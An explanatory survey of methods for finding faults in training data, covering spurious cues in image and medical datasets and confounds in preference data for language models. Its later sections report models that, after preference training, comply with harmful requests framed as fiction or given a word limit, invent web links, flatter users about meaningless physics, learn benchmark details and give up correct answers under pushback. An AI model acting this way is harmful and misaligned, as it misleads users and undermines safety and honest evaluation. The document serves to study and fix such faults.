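Some cues are hard to paste into other pictures because they look different each time. For these, Anders and colleagues fitted a concept vector to pictures with and without the cue, then added it to the activations of other pictures. With scores scaled so that the largest for each picture is 1, adding the vector for mannequin heads lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Adding the vector for a grey border, found around some mountain bike pictures, also lowered accuracy.

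This is weaker evidence than a paste test, because it shows that the network responds to the vector, but the vector may contain more than the cue. Anders and colleagues checked this with attribution maps for the vector. At one layer the map was bright on both the mannequin's head and the stole, and at a later layer almost only on the head. The rounded corners could not be separated from the other features, because every picture that had them also showed the same person in the same blue stole.

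The class "laptop" contains a large group of near-copies. They show one computer-drawn laptop from the same angle on a white background, and only the image printed on the lid differs. The network learned the outline of this particular lid. Each picture is correctly labelled, but together they add much less variety than one would expect from their number.

For other possible cues, the only evidence is a person's interpretation of concept maps. For example, Graziani and colleagues found dog fur among the concepts for "police van". The network may be using police dogs to recognise the vans, or the fur may have little effect on its answer. Testing it on photographs of dogs without a van would show whether dogs alone are enough to make it answer "police van".

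### Cues that trigger a class by themselves

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues ran that kind of test on many ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). They call a spurious cue harmful if it is enough to make a model predict the class when the object is missing.

Their search uses the last layer before the output. They multiply each activation by its weight for a class, which gives a list of contributions that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then find the directions along which these lists vary most across the class's training images.

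Suppose the average hummingbird picture has the contributions (4, 2), which add up to 6, and another has (7, 6), which add up to 13. The difference between the lists is (3, 4), which lies entirely along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has length 5. The entries of this direction add up to 1.4, so it contributes

5 × 1.4 = 7

points to the score, which is the whole gap between 6 and 13. If the pictures that score highest along this direction all show a bird feeder, the feeder is probably responsible for those points.

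For each class, a person looked at ten directions. For each direction, they saw the five training pictures that scored highest along it, attribution maps, and a picture generated to score high along it. They marked the direction as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the list, 322 spurious features remained, across 233 of the 1,000 classes.

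In ImageNet, 15% of the hummingbird training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks classified them as "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees, which have their own class in ImageNet.

These are ordinary photographs, so the result can't come from clumsy editing. But Neuhaus and colleagues searched for them using the same directions, which favours pictures with a strong response. The test therefore shows that a feeder can trigger the answer, but gives little evidence of how often an average feeder would.

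The count of 233 classes includes only those where Neuhaus and colleagues found a cue strong enough to replace the object. Dreyer and colleagues used a broader criterion in their audit, counting any reliance on a spurious or background concept, and found it in all 26 classes they examined. The search by Neuhaus and colleagues also covered only ten directions per class, so it probably missed some cues.

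### Shirt collars in Adience

In Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces, shirt collars are common on men but rare on women. Anders and colleagues trained a network that predicted gender correctly for 94% of the test pictures. They then fitted a concept vector to pictures of men with and without collars. When they added this vector to the activations at a late layer, the average probability of "male" rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

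The experiment did not test the effect of adding a collar to a picture, and the collar vector also responded to other features. Its attribution maps highlighted uncovered ears, another common cue for men in this collection, and in pictures of women they sometimes marked long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar. The experiment therefore shows that the network uses something associated with collars among men, and the collar is likely to be a large part of it. Comparing the error rates for women with and without collars would be a more direct test.

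### Band-aids, rulers and cameras in skin images

ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 pictures of moles, skin cancers and other marks on the skin. Colourful band-aids appear only beside common moles, which are harmless. A network that learns this link could classify a cancer as a mole if there is a band-aid next to it.

Researchers already knew about the band-aids when Anders and colleagues tested their influence, again by adding a concept vector at a late layer. The average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The figure of 0.11 presumably excludes pictures of moles. These make up about half of the pictures, and their correct class is "mole", so the average over all pictures could not have fallen below about 0.45. The change is still large, and the attribution maps for this vector were bright almost only on the band-aids.

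Pahde and colleagues found several more cues by clustering attribution scores from an inner layer, one class at a time. The model relied on rulers in one cluster of images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and on reflections and skin markings in clusters of images of benign keratoses, which are harmless growths. The same kind of clustering on the input pixels did not group the rulers, probably because their position varies between images.

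Pahde and colleagues found that the network uses ruler features for moles and benign keratoses as well as melanoma, and that the ruler neurons for keratoses are exactly the same as those for melanoma. A ruler therefore doesn't necessarily make the network predict melanoma. Rulers occur in every class, so their effect on a particular picture is hard to determine without adding or removing one.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, approached the same collection from the other side. Their method, G-AUDIT, starts from recorded attributes of each picture, such as its year or the patient's age, and needs no concepts. It computes two numbers. Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the picture. A shortcut needs both. These are the results when the task is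 to separate malignant from benign pictures:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Age is fairly informative about the label in this collection but hard to infer from a picture of a mole, while skin colour is easier to infer but almost unrelated to the label. The year and the size of the picture are both informative and easy to infer, even though Drenkow and colleagues had cropped and resized all pictures to the same dimensions. The network has no direct access to the original height, so it must be detecting something correlated with it, such as the camera or the clinic. The bluish tint that Pahde and colleagues found among the melanoma concepts could be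 a trace of this kind.

Drenkow and colleagues estimate that such a shortcut could, at worst, lower the area under the curve by about 0.2. They measured this with an artificial attribute that was as informative as the real ones, so it doesn't show that any network lost this much because of the year or the height. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), was tested more strongly, with planted marks and hundreds of trained models, and it reliably identified marks that were almost invisible.

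G-AUDIT can only examine attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found known problems such as watermarks on X-rays, but it would need a column in the data that records which X-rays have a watermark. Concept discovery doesn't need that column and could help to create it.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of a dataset that combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The two clinics use different cameras, and rulers are common only in the cancer clinic's pictures. A network trained on this dataset can learn to associate the cancer clinic's camera and rulers with cancer, but neither association holds for photographs taken with a phone. The article also mentions a network that produced 40% more false positives on pictures with clinicians' skin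 markings, but doesn't name the study.

### Endoscopy, X-rays and patient records

Pahde and colleagues found similar cues in two other medical datasets. HyperKvasir contains 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, and the instrument's tube is visible mostly in images without disease. One of the network's prototypes for the disease-free class consisted of images with the tube. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, pacemakers are more common among patients with an enlarged heart, and the X-rays with pacemakers formed a separate cluster.

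A pacemaker indicates heart disease, unlike a copyright tag, which has no medical meaning. But a pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, and a network that relies on it may miss patients who have not yet been treated. Drenkow and colleagues mention a similar case, in which networks recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Patients who still need a diagnosis are the least likely to have a drain.

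For the tubes and pacemakers, the evidence consists of clusters, prototypes and attribution scores. Pahde and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy only for marks that they had planted themselves. They put each mark on part of one class, trained a network, and then put it on all the test samples:

| Dataset | Planted mark | Share of one class | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark everywhere |
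|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% of melanomas | 87% | 28% |
| HyperKvasir | Timestamp | 10% of "disease" | 97% | 60% |
| CheXpert | Extra brightness | 10% of enlarged hearts | 81% | 42% |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | Noise in one channel | 50% of one heart condition | 96% | 94% |

A mark on only a tenth of one class can evidently do serious damage. The small drop for the heart recordings understates the damage, because the network distinguishes 23 conditions and the noise mainly affects one. The false positive rate for that condition rose from 0% to 43%.

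The real cues may well do less damage than the planted ones because they are less reliable clues to the class. During training, a planted mark appears only in images of its class, while a pacemaker also appears in some images of healthy patients.

It is also unclear how many samples have the real cues. Pahde and colleagues used existing labels for some of these cues. When they ranked the pictures by a concept vector, they found rulers and pacemakers that the labels had missed. The ranking worked well at suitable layers. At one such layer in VGG-16, a randomly chosen X-ray with a pacemaker scored higher than one without in 98% of cases, compared with 70% at an early layer.

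Patient records have similar faults. Drenkow and colleagues examined 5,201 passages from clinical notes that experts had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. The data can still be unfair to some groups, because the specialties have very different patients. All obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the collection are women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients are Black. In intensive care records, a model could easily detect that a temperature was missing, which may reflect the hospital's routines more than the patient.

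### From a fault to a wrong answer

Once the model is in use, a cue can cause errors either by being absent, which reduces support for the right class, or by appearing with another class, which adds support for the wrong answer.

| Type of fault | Cue is absent | Cue appears with another class |
|---|---|---|
| Source mark | A horse without the tag scores lower | A car with the tag becomes a horse |
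| Near-copies | A laptop seen from another angle scores lower | A flat box with the same outline becomes a laptop |
| Context | A hummingbird on a branch scores lower | A bee on a feeder becomes a hummingbird |
| Equipment | A melanoma on a phone picture scores lower | A melanoma beside a band-aid becomes a mole |
| Population | A sick patient at a hospital with few cases scores lower | A healthy patient at a hospital with many cases becomes sick |

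Researchers have demonstrated both errors for the horse tag and the error with the bee. The other errors are plausible, and the experiments with concept vectors support the one with the band-aid. The hospital example comes from networks meant to detect pneumonia on X-rays. Pahde and colleagues recount that these networks also learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia rates differed between systems.

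Most of the experiments add a cue rather than remove one. A watermark is easier to paste than to erase, but adding cues leaves the first column of the table largely untested. That column could matter more in medicine, because a model may overlook a disease when a ruler or drain is missing.

A fault in the data may also cause no errors. The neural network trained on PASCAL VOC largely ignored the tag that misled the Fisher vector model. Anders and colleagues saw similar differences when they coloured 20% of the training pictures of one digit, trained a network, and then coloured every test picture. They repeated this for all ten digits, with a different colour for each. Accuracy fell below 30% for at least five digits, but the networks for 2 and 4 hardly learned the link between colour and digit, although their training data had the same share of coloured pictures.

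## Can concepts show what a preference dataset will teach before training?

They can to some extent. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared the features of chosen and rejected responses in about 260,000 preference pairs. From this they predicted quite accurately which features would become more common in a language model's answers after training on the pairs, but less accurately which kinds of prompt would bring out a particular change. They also found several behaviours in the data that its makers probably didn't mean to teach, such as inventing web links in answers on sensitive topics.

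### What a model learns from a pair

In a preference pair, the marks for the chosen and the rejected response can come from people, from simple rules or from another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. It keeps a copy of this starting model, and for each pair it compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the responses:

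margin = log(new ÷ old probability of chosen) − log(new ÷ old probability of rejected)

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Before training, the model and the copy are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is log 2 + log 2 = 1.39. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

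This formula doesn't depend on why one response was better. Suppose a user asks where to get help with debts. The chosen response gives sound advice and three links, and the rejected one gives vague advice and no links. The model can lower its loss by giving sounder advice or by adding links, and adding links is probably easier to learn if many other chosen responses have them too.

A confound in preference data is a property that correlates with being chosen but doesn't make a response better. Length is the best-known example. Links are a trickier one, because a link to the right page does improve an answer, but a model can learn to write text that looks like a link without learning any real URLs.

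Preference data can also contain mislabelled pairs, where the rejected response is the better one and swapping the two labels corrects the pair. A confounded pair may already be labelled correctly, like a watermarked image of a kingfisher with the label "kingfisher".

### Which properties win

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for such properties in two stages. They first identify how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, which they call measurable preferences. If both responses always use bullet points, for example, the dataset can't show whether people like bullet points. They then identify which of these differences predict the choice, which they call expressed preferences.

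They turn each response into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder with only 32 features rewrites this difference, using about four features per pair. A language model then describes each feature after seeing five pairs where it is strong. Finally, they fit a formula to the choices for each feature:

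probability that A wins = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in response A minus the amount in response B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and a, b and c are fitted parameters. Without the length term, b could reflect an advantage that comes from length rather than headings, because responses with headings tend to be longer.

They applied this to seven datasets. These are some of the effects, with length held constant:

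| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of an assistant) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Gives a joke instead of advice | +3% |

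LMArena and HH-RLHF contain opposite preferences about refusals, so mixing them may have unpredictable results. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe material. Users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe one. A developer who wants a safe model would regard these pairs as mislabelled, even though the votes reflected what users preferred.

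To check that these pairs matter, Movva and colleagues swapped the preference labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which scores responses. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%; random guessing would score 25%. Searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same pairs, but only if someone had already thought to look for refusals.

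In the sustainability result, the annotators were probably penalising irrelevance rather than environmentalism. Three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the responses raised sustainability where it had little to do with the question. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject, even when a user asks about it.

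The 32 features miss some of what predicts the choices, and a confound could be in what they miss. Used together, they predicted the choices with an average area under the curve of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the text. Guessing gives 0.5, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

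*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* had already used the general approach to suggest why some texts do better than others, such as why some headlines get more clicks. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work by Movva and colleagues, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six preference datasets. The main alternative is to ask a language model to write down the principles behind a set of choices, as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) does. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this alternative, which missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena.

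### Finding links without any marks

Data for ordinary fine-tuning has prompts and example answers but no rejected responses. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) therefore look for features that occur together unusually often. They feed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 named features are active anywhere in it. The text can come from any source because the reader only labels it.

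For two features that occur in shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts, and together in a share p₁₂, they compute

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁ × p₂)) / −log p₁₂

NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. Suppose 5% of prompts are about mathematics, 2% of answers express hope, and 1.8% of samples have both. By chance, only 0.1% of samples would have both, so the NPMI is 2.89 / 4.02 = 0.72. Jiang and colleagues ignore pairs of features with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because the link between them is obvious.

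One test mixed ten texts containing planted correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, with 990 others. The features revealed these correlations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found the planted ones only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

They then searched 10,000 samples of the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, an openly documented language model. Features for mathematics in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for hope in the answer, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The data's makers had prompted the model that generated these answers to include it. Tulu 3 learned to use the phrase too, mostly for multi-part problems that featured a character, and sometimes for programming questions of that form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never used it.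 This habit is harmless, but a model could learn a harmful one the same way.

### The Goodfire method

Bhalla and colleagues combine elements of both approaches. Like Movva and colleagues, they look at what separates chosen from rejected responses, but they use features from the model about to be trained and analyse each topic separately. They did the work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal features of models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method to developers.

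Their main test uses Dolci, an open preference dataset that the research institute Ai2 made for training the Olmo models (Ai2, 2026). The model is Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning on Dolci's example answers but before DPO. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. The main text places the autoencoder at layer 24, while the appendix places it at layer 20 and describes different training texts, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

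The method first groups features that tend to be active in the same texts, because an autoencoder often splits one behaviour, such as refusing, into several narrow features. This gives 814 feature clusters.

Next they group the preference pairs by what the responses are about. For each pair, they record how often each feature cluster is active in the two responses combined, ignoring which one is chosen. They set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and sort the rest into 512 data clusters, with a median size of 401 pairs. If they had grouped the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, every group would favour one kind of response by construction, so finding such a preference would be uninformative.

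Only then do they use the marks. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the features in a cluster is the pair's signed score u. For each combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, the result is

Δ = average u inside the data cluster − average u outside it

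Suppose the feature cluster "links" has two features, "web address" and "list of sources", and the dataset has four pairs on two topics:

| Pair | Topic | Chosen response | Rejected response | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitive advice | Both features | Neither | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive advice | Web address | Neither | 0.5 |
| 3 | Programming | Both features | Web address | 0.5 |
| 4 | Programming | Web address | Web address | 0 |

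The average is 0.75 for sensitive advice and 0.25 for programming, so Δ for links in sensitive advice is 0.5. Chosen responses have more links in both topics, but the difference is larger for sensitive advice.

Subtracting the outside average corrects for length, since longer responses have more chances to contain any feature. But it also hides any difference that is the same in every topic. If chosen responses had more links by the same amount in every topic, Δ would be 0 everywhere, yet DPO would still push the model towards links. To catch such a confound, a user has to check the plain average too. Goodfire's public viewer helps by marking whether each feature cluster occurs mostly in chosen or rejected responses.

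### Checking a result on two halves

Some of these differences will be noise, so Bhalla and colleagues split the dataset into odd and even rows, compute Δ on each half, and keep a combination only if the signs agree. In the example, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the odd rows and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on the even rows, so they keep the combination.

This check is weak by itself, because the two signs would agree half the time even with no real effect. The 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters make about 417,000 combinations, so many could pass by chance. Ranking the results by the smaller of the two half-sample effects gives more protection, because a combination must show a large difference in both halves to reach the top.

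Chance differences are larger in small data clusters. The smallest cluster has 28 pairs and the largest has 2,025, so if scores vary equally within both, noise produces effects about 8.5 times as large in the smallest. Bhalla and colleagues avoid ranking by statistical strength instead of effect size because that would favour large clusters with tiny effects. Goodfire also warns in its viewer that its measure of statistical strength is too high to treat as an ordinary significance test.

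Splitting by rows doesn't deal with repeated material either. If 40 pairs come from one template, about 20 end up in each half, and the halves will give similar results because they contain nearly the same text. The model may well learn from all 40, so the result may still be right, but the second half adds little evidence that it holds beyond that template.

### Starting from the prompt

A second version of the method groups pairs by their prompts, which matters for behaviours that are good in some contexts and bad in others. For example, a general preference for refusals could mean that the data favours refusing dangerous requests, or harmless requests for advice.

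Bhalla and colleagues cluster the features active in prompts, and separately cluster response features by how their strength differs between chosen and rejected responses. For each prompt cluster, they select the pairs that express it most strongly. They then take the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and again subtract the average for the remaining pairs. This gives hypotheses such as "when the prompt is about speculative physics, chosen responses contain more praise than usual". Many of these clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs).

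### How well the predictions held

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster changed. Then they compared these changes with the differences between chosen and rejected responses in the data.

A straight line through the predictions accounts for 90% of the variation in the observed changes for the dataset-wide view (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the prompt-specific view (R² = 0.58). Bhalla and colleagues say the prompt-specific figure is lower because many prompt clusters are rare and may be too small to change the model noticeably.

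An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test used prompts from the dataset itself, so it doesn't establish how well the predictions hold for other prompts. The same autoencoder also measured the concepts in both the data and the model's answers. If its "link" feature also responds to footnotes, it will do so in both, and the correlation can stay high even though the feature's name is wrong.

A few large changes can also dominate R². For example, 99 feature clusters might have predicted and observed changes that are unrelated and have a typical size of 1, while one more cluster, perhaps for bold type, has a predicted and observed change of 30. R² would then be 0.81, although the predictions would be useless for all but that one cluster. There is no sign that the real result is this extreme, but R² alone doesn't show how well the method predicts small changes, which people are most likely to miss.

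Features measure how the model represents the differences between responses, but what it will learn from those differences is still a prediction. Goodfire therefore overstates the advantage of its approach when it argues that features directly measure what training will teach, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess. Bhalla and colleagues also don't compare their R² with results from text embeddings or another model's features. Because DPO is designed to move a model towards chosen responses, a simple count of links, emojis and headings might also predict a good part of the change.

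Comparing only the two responses also ignores what the model would have written itself. Suppose caution is scored from 0 to 10, and the model's own answer to a dangerous question scores 9, the chosen response 4 and the rejected one 1. The difference of +3 between the two responses predicts a more cautious model. But both are much less cautious than the model's own answer, so learning to imitate the chosen one could make the model less cautious.

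### What they found in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues followed up some of the hypotheses by testing the trained model's behaviour. This evidence is easier to interpret than R², because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

| Prompts | Change after DPO | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, often framed as fiction | Fewer refusals | Standard safety tests |
| Requests for resources on sensitive topics | More links, nearly all invented | Number of links in the answers |
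| Nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics | More praise for the user | Ratings by a language model |
| An odd kind of fan fiction | More willing to write it | Ratings by a language model |
| Questions taken from well-known benchmarks | Names the benchmark more often | Share of correct answers |

The dataset-wide view revealed the loss of refusals, and the prompt-specific view revealed the other four. The most surprising findings therefore come from the prompt-specific view, which has an R² of 0.58, but Goodfire's announcement gives only the R² of 0.9.

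In the pairs behind the drop in refusals, the prompt often sets up a story in which real-world rules don't apply, then asks for help with something dangerous or illegal. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model complied with a new request presented as research for a novel, which it had refused before. The drop in refusals also appeared in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, which learned from Tulu 3's preference data instead of Dolci.

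After DPO, though, the models also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. Some of the change is therefore an improvement, and reversing all of it would produce a model that refuses too much. As with the LMArena votes, the faulty pairs are closer to mislabelled than confounded, because the chosen response is the one a safety-minded developer would reject.

The invented links come from a real confound. Chosen answers contain links more often, and the model learned to produce links without learning which pages exist. Someone who only counted links might think the answers had improved. The features showed Goodfire where to look, but it discovered the problem by checking the links by hand.

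The physics result shows how a broad test can miss a narrow change. Scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed after DPO, partly because the model already flattered users a lot. Flattery increased in answers to grand but meaningless physics ideas, which the earlier model had discussed neutrally. A test would need several questions about such ideas to detect the increase, and few people would think to include them.

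In the fan fiction, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses describe the scene vividly, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since the stories are crude but harmless and refusing to write them is arguably worse. Bhalla and colleagues also found a much larger cluster of such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the preference pairs are probably not the only source of the behaviour.

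The benchmark result could matter more to developers than the fish. A model may score well on a test because it has learned details of that test, and such a score is a poor guide to what the model can do elsewhere.

Bhalla and colleagues describe these as some of the most interesting results. They don't report how many of the top-ranked hypotheses they tested or how many were wrong. Someone using the method on a new dataset therefore can't tell whether to expect one real problem among the first five hypotheses or among the first fifty.

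A developer could also use the same features to compare a model's answers before and after training, as the validation did. This requires a training run, but it measures the change directly. The advantage of prediction is that it points to particular pairs, which the developer can read and change before training.

### Who stands behind the results

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into Silico, a platform for people who train models. Some claims in its announcement are stronger than those in the paper. For example, the announcement presents a planted habit of mentioning goblins as proof that the method can find a known fault, but the paper uses that habit only to test ways of suppressing a known fault.

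Ai2 has less reason to exaggerate faults in its own dataset, and its account supports the main finding. It accepts that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and writes that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to individual pairs in Dolci. But Ai2 relies on Goodfire's experiments and doesn't report replicating them. It also has its own interest, since the article promotes the openness of its models and data. Ai2 writes that training made Olmo more willing to produce the fish stories, but the test in the paper used Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolci.

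Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, the training recipes and versions of Olmo from before and after DPO, so another group could make its own predictions from the pairs and compare them with existing models.

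## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the samples that taught it?

An unwanted behaviour can sometimes be traced to the samples that taught it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, took a harmful behaviour that a language model had learned during DPO, ranked the preference pairs by how well they matched it, and removed the top 8%. After retraining, the behaviour was 63% less common. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same method on a different behaviour, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and found that removing twice as many pairs hardly helped.

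### Turning a behaviour into a vector

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in Ai2's Olmo series. The model refuses plainly harmful requests both before and after DPO. But the post-DPO version often complies if the request includes a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in at most 50 words, the post-DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts and the pre-DPO version in none.

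To compare this change with the training data, Xiao and Aranguri turn both into vectors. They feed all the responses to the version from before DPO and average its activations over the tokens of each response:

behaviour vector = activations for the answer after DPO − activations for the answer before DPO

pair vector = activations for the chosen response − activations for the rejected response

They average the behaviour vector over 150 prompts, then rank the pairs by the cosine between each pair vector and this average.

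Suppose there are only two activations. On one prompt, the old refusal gives (1, 1) and the new harmful answer gives (6, 4), a difference of (5, 3). On another prompt the difference is (3, 3), so the average is (4, 3), which has length 5. Three training pairs might then score as follows:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pair vector | Cosine with (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request: (6, 5) | Refuses: (3, 1) | (3, 4) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
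| Refuses: (3, 1) | Complies with a harmful request: (6, 5) | (−3, −4) | −0.96 |
| Long recipe: (2, 6) | Short recipe: (5, 2) | (−3, 4) | 0 |

DPO on the top pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour. The pair below it is the same pair with its labels swapped, so it pushes the model the other way. The recipes don't affect the ranking.

The cosine does not measure how much the two responses differ. A pair whose responses differed by only (0.03, 0.04) would also score 0.96, though it would probably teach the model much less.

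In the real data, the scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. The highest-scoring pairs had prompts for sexual, crude or mocking material, often with detailed instructions on style, and the chosen response complied. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refused a similar prompt, so the dataset contained examples of both behaviours.

To check the vector, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the activations of the earlier version. This made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction. The vector therefore seems to capture this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

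### Did the top pairs cause it?

A high cosine shows that a pair resembles the behaviour, but the pair may not have caused it. To test for cause, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, repeated DPO from the same starting point, and counted harmful answers to 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% |
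| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Removal is the cleanest of these tests because it adds nothing new. If the effects of pairs are additive, each of the top 30,000 pairs contributed about 20 times as much as the average remaining pair.

Swapping gives a larger reduction, but it also adds 30,000 examples in which refusing is the better answer. Those examples could make the model refuse more even if the original pairs had done no harm. The 78% is therefore weaker evidence of mislabelled pairs than Xiao and Aranguri suggest. Reading the pairs gives better evidence, though some cases are still debatable, such as a rude but harmless poem.

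The 84% is hard to compare with the other two figures. Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri identified the four whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing every pair with a response from any of the four would delete about 37% of the dataset, more than four times as much as the first test. The result also comes from a variant of the ranking that scores a pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 behaviour vectors, instead of its similarity to their average. Other rankings selected different sets of four models, so it isn't clear that these four are the worst overall.

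### Rivals, costs and side effects

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with two others. The first used a gradient method, which ranked pairs higher if they would change the model's weights in the same direction as examples of the harmful behaviour. The second used a model judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate how toxic each response was, and ranked pairs higher if the chosen response was more toxic than the rejected one.

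The probe did best when 30,000 pairs were removed or swapped. Both rival methods did better than the probe at the smallest removal, 3,000 pairs. This matters to a developer who wants to delete as little data as possible or plans to read every flagged pair.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. But the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 harmful requests and generated 100 answers to each from both versions of the model, both with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. At the judge's price per response, that scoring would cost about $2,000, although short refusals are cheaper to score. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts but the judge didn't need them, so for a single behaviour the judge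 may well have been the cheapest overall.

Removing pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following. Swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score, and the drop grew with the number of swaps. According to the main text, removal did not make the model refuse more harmless requests, but an appendix shows a slight increase in these refusals after removal and after swapping. An increase would not be surprising, since some of the top pairs rewarded the model for answering requests that were crude but harmless.

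### Scoring data by character trait

The method of Xiao and Aranguri needs a model that has already learned the behaviour. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can score data before any training because they start from a character trait such as dishonesty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a plain description of the trait is enough to produce the vector automatically. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't.

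To score a training sample, Chen and colleagues compare its response with the one the model would have written itself:

score = v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response)

Suppose the direction v is (0.6, 0.8) and a training response has activations (5, 10), so its projection onto v is 11. If the model's own response has activations (3, 4), its projection is 5 and the score is 11 − 5 = 6. If the model's own response has activations (6, 8), its projection is 10 and the score is only 1, because the model already behaves much like the training sample. Comparing only the chosen and rejected responses would miss this difference, because it leaves out the model's own response.

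Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning moved a model further along a trait's persona vector, the model showed that trait more strongly. They proposed scoring datasets with these vectors to flag suspicious ones before fine-tuning.

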